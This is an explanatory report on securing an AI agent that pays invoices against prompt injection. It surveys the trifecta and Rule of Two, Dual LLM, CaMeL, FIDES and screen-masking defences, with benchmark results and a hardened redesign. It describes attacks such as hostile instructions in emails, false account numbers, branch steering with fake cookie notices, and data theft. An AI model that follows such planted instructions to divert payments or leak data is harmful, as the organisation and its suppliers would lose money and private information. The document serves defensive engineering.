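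The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical procurement agent much like the invoice agent. An organisation gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews its permissions only once. An attacker who takes over a minor tool connected to the agent can change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent took these actions. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Letting an agent pay invoices and edit bank details without supervision goes well beyond that advice.

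Limiting an agent's outside connections makes data harder to steal. In August 2026 the NCSC published interim advice after several incidents in which AI models had acted without authorisation. According to SC Media UK, it advises companies to block an agent's network connections by default, allow only the necessary ones, and use short-lived credentials. CIR Magazine reports that the NCSC also advises companies to be able to shut an agent down quickly. The NCSC is still preparing formal guidance.

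An approved destination can still receive stolen data if the agent can write anything there. An article from the security company Sophos in SC Media recommends "sealed" tools, which let the agent choose an operation and its parameters but not write the network request. A separate program holds the password and makes the request in a fixed form. This protects the password, but the agent can still choose a harmful parameter, such as the wrong supplier.

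### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", warns in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. If an agent has all three, an attacker can plant an instruction that makes the agent find the data and send it out.

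The trifecta doesn't cover every attack on the invoice agent, because a false payment can do harm without revealing anything private. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the third property. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- **C:** it changes something or communicates externally.

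An agent that needs all three should have human approval or another reliable check. The travel assistant in Meta's example reads the web (A) and has the user's private information (B), so a person confirms each booking or deposit. A research assistant that reads web pages and submits forms (A and C) runs in a browser without the user's logins. An internal coding agent (B and C) reads only material from authors the company trusts.

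An agent can sometimes switch from one pair to another during a session. For example, it might browse the web without access to private data, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

Meta says the rule doesn't replace least privilege and is a poor fit for background work where human approval is disruptive or ineffective. The original invoice agent has this problem because it has all three properties and runs unattended.

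### Keeping the planner away from untrusted content

Another approach is to split the agent in two. In Willison's Dual LLM pattern, a privileged model plans the work and uses tools, while a quarantined model with no tools reads untrusted content. The privileged model never reads that content, so an instruction in an email can't add an action to its plan.

The attacker can still corrupt the data. If the plan is to read an account number from an invoice and send a payment to that account, a false number will divert the money without changing any step of the plan. CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system, addresses this weakness. Willison explains that it turns the user's request into a program in a Python-like language, then checks each step's inputs and outputs so that data goes only where it should.

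The general method is information-flow control, which attaches labels to data and uses them to decide which actions to allow. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a Microsoft system called FIDES that uses two kinds of label:

- An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted. Combining the two gives an untrusted result.
- A confidentiality label can list who may read the data. Combining two items leaves only the people on both lists:

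readers(A and B together) = readers(A) ∩ readers(B)

Suppose finance and purchasing staff may read a price list, while finance staff and one supplier may read an email. Only finance staff may read a summary of both, so the harness would block any attempt to send it to the supplier.

If the planner read a stranger's email, its whole conversation would become untrusted and the harness would block payments from then on. FIDES avoids this by storing the email in a variable, a named container that the planner can refer to without reading its contents. When the planner needs information from the email, a quarantined model extracts it in a fixed format, such as a date or a yes-or-no answer.

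Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's simulated office tasks. It stopped every injection in the benchmark with suitable policies, but without policy checks, practical attacks still worked on every planner tested, including FIDES. Under enforced policies, FIDES with GPT-4o completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner. Hiding and revealing data reduced usefulness by 6.3% when the checks were switched off.

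### Why screenshots are harder

A tool for sending email has separate fields for the recipient and the message, so a harness can label each one, but a screenshot mixes the website's own buttons with strangers' comments. The effect of a click also depends on what is under the cursor, and an agent usually has to look at the screen before choosing the next click.

In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write the entire plan before any model processed the screen. The plan includes branches such as "if a cookie notice is visible, close it". A quarantined vision model checks these conditions and locates the buttons. Plans for text-based tools in AgentDojo averaged 4.9 tool calls and 3.7 branches, compared with 41.1 and 39.7 for computer tasks.

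They report that the design kept up to 57% of the performance of a leading model when allowed five attempts per task. Of 109 tasks in the set for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the protected agent completed 62 within five attempts but only 31 on the first. An agent can safely retry a search, but a company wouldn't want it to make five attempts at a payment.

The fixed plan is also vulnerable to what Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. A false cookie notice inside an advert led the vision model to click a link to the attacker's site, although the plan never changed. They also altered an advert's pixels so that the vision model returned the wrong location, and this attack got past their strongest check. *Secure-CUA* (2026) describes a similar weakness, where a plan can fix the description of a button but still rely on a vision model to find it.

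*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) lets the planner see the page but covers the untrusted parts with labelled boxes. The planner can query a quarantined model about a box, but the answer can only be a number, a date, yes or no, or a choice from a list. On ten purpose-built websites, agents completed about as many tasks as without the defence, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. No attack succeeded in a separate test with strengthened injections.

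Those results depend on correct labels, which the researchers had supplied for the purpose-built sites. When Seip and colleagues used the method's automatic labelling, it left 37 to 44% of the untrusted free text visible. They used a broader definition of untrusted content than Nikolić and colleagues, which may explain some of the difference.

Their own system, SA-CUA, covers everything by default and reveals only what its rules identify as trusted. It missed no untrusted free text in 160 hand-labelled screens, but it also hid 56 to 77% of the trusted elements on web pages. The table shows their results with GPT-5.6-Luna as the planner:

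| Measure | No defence | CaMeL for computer use | SA-CUA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded by adding a harmful step | 38.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Attacks that succeeded by substituting a false value | 38.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary desktop tasks completed | 58.3% | 8.3% | 38.9% |
| Ordinary web tasks completed | 91.9% | 19.2% | 49.5% |

SA-CUA used 7.5 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, or 4.2 times with caching. It also doesn't prevent leaks of confidential data.

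The second row is the most relevant to invoices. A false account number has the same format as a real one, so restricting the quarantined model's answers to account numbers wouldn't help. SA-CUA requires a separate check, called endorsement, before it uses such a value. A component that hasn't seen the value uses trusted sources to work out what to expect, and ordinary code compares the value with that expectation. An invoice system can do the same by comparing the account number with a protected supplier record.

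A company can avoid much of this difficulty by connecting its agent to the accounting system through an API instead of having it click through screens.

### Whether products have adopted these designs

By late 2026, adoption was partial. That spring, the Sophos article in SC Media had reported that no mainstream agent harness had adopted CaMeL or the Dual LLM pattern, citing Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot's agent and Gemini CLI as examples.

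In *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (20 May 2026), Microsoft announced the release of FIDES within its Agent Framework. This is the clearest case of a major company shipping information-flow control. But Agent Framework is a toolkit for developers, not a finished agent, so a company that builds on it still has to decide which sources to trust and which actions to restrict.

Google has adopted related ideas. Its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform checks proposed tool calls against the user's intent and written rules, according to UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise*. Nikolić and colleagues describe how Chrome uses a model isolated from web content to check each action, and limits which sites' data the agent can access. Checking actions is less restrictive than keeping the planner from reading any untrusted content.

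### Whether detection is worth the money

Willison is deeply suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because 95% is too low for web security, where an attacker can keep trying until something gets through. The Sophos article in SC Media advises companies to assume that attackers will compromise the model. It cites *The Attacker Moves Second*, in which human attackers defeated all 12 of the defences tested.

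David C largely agrees. He recommends relying more on fixed limits to what the system can do than on keeping malicious content away from the model. He also warns against products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. If a company can't tolerate the remaining risk, he says, the task may not suit a language model.

One argument for detection is that many attackers are not so persistent. A detector that catches 95% of attacks copied without changes removes most of the routine ones, and its alerts can show which supplier's website or mailbox needs attention. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, argues that a company can't solve injection once and move on. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners include injection filters among the controls that can partially reduce the risk.

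Structural limits can also make an agent much less useful. Seip and colleagues tried ten of their hardest attacks on Claude Opus 5 with its default safety classifiers. None succeeded, and the agent completed all ten legitimate tasks. Ten tests are too few to show that it is safe, but a company that needs an agent to read and compare websites may reasonably prefer it to a structurally limited agent that completes half as many tasks.

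Both sides are right, but about different attackers. BrowseSafe-Guard blocked nearly all the original injections, but attackers who could revise them usually got through. A company should spend first on limits wherever it can state a firm rule, such as "pay only the account on record". Detection is more valuable where no such rule exists, such as when an agent summarises reviews, and it is a useful source of evidence everywhere. A company should not relax a limit on payments because its detector scores well.

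*NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (Waters, 2025) reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) plans to adapt SP 800-53, its existing catalogue of security controls for federal systems, to AI systems, including agents. The catalogue already covers access limits and audit records, so a company can start on both before the AI version is released.

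### The invoice agent with limits in place

The company could rebuild its agent like this:

1. A reading model with no tools handles one email and its attachments at a time. It returns only fixed fields, such as the supplier number, order number, invoice number, amount and account number.
2. Ordinary software compares these fields with the purchase order, the delivery record and the supplier record. It rejects duplicate invoices and any account number that doesn't match.
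3. The planning model receives only the results of these checks. It can propose a payment or refer the invoice to a person, but it can't edit a supplier record.
4. The payment software takes the account number from the supplier record, never from the invoice. It enforces daily totals as well as limits on each payment, and a person approves each batch.
5. Staff make any change to bank details themselves, after telephoning a number that was already on file.
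6. Web searches run in a separate session with no mailbox, logins or payment tools. The session can open only approved sites and returns only fixed fields.
7. Emails to suppliers use standard wording and go only to addresses on record. The agent saves no free-text notes between tasks.
8. A detector still checks all outside content, and an alert sends the invoice to a person.

Much of this is ordinary accounting software, and the model mainly reads documents. The company loses some convenience because new suppliers, changed bank details and invoices without a purchase order have to wait for staff.

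These limits deal with the worst outcomes in the earlier threat table, but some harms remain:

| Attack | Effect of the new limits | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|
| False account number on an invoice | The payment goes to the account on record | The real supplier's payment may be late while staff investigate |
| Hostile instruction in an email or image | The reading model can't act on it | It may return a wrong amount or order number that still passes the checks |
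| Inflated invoice | The software compares it with the order and delivery | The company may overpay by a small amount that the checks allow |
| Attempt to steal data | The reading model has only one message, and outgoing emails use standard wording | An attacker who controls a supplier's mailbox can read emails sent to that supplier |
| Flood of suspicious invoices | Each goes to a person | Payments are late, and tired staff may approve a bad one |
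| Request to change bank details | Staff telephone the supplier | The caller may reach a dishonest employee, or skip the call |

The case in the last row could cause the largest loss. Once a false account number is in the supplier record, the software will check every later invoice against it. Until someone phones the supplier, the software will hold the supplier's genuine invoices as suspicious and pass the attacker's.
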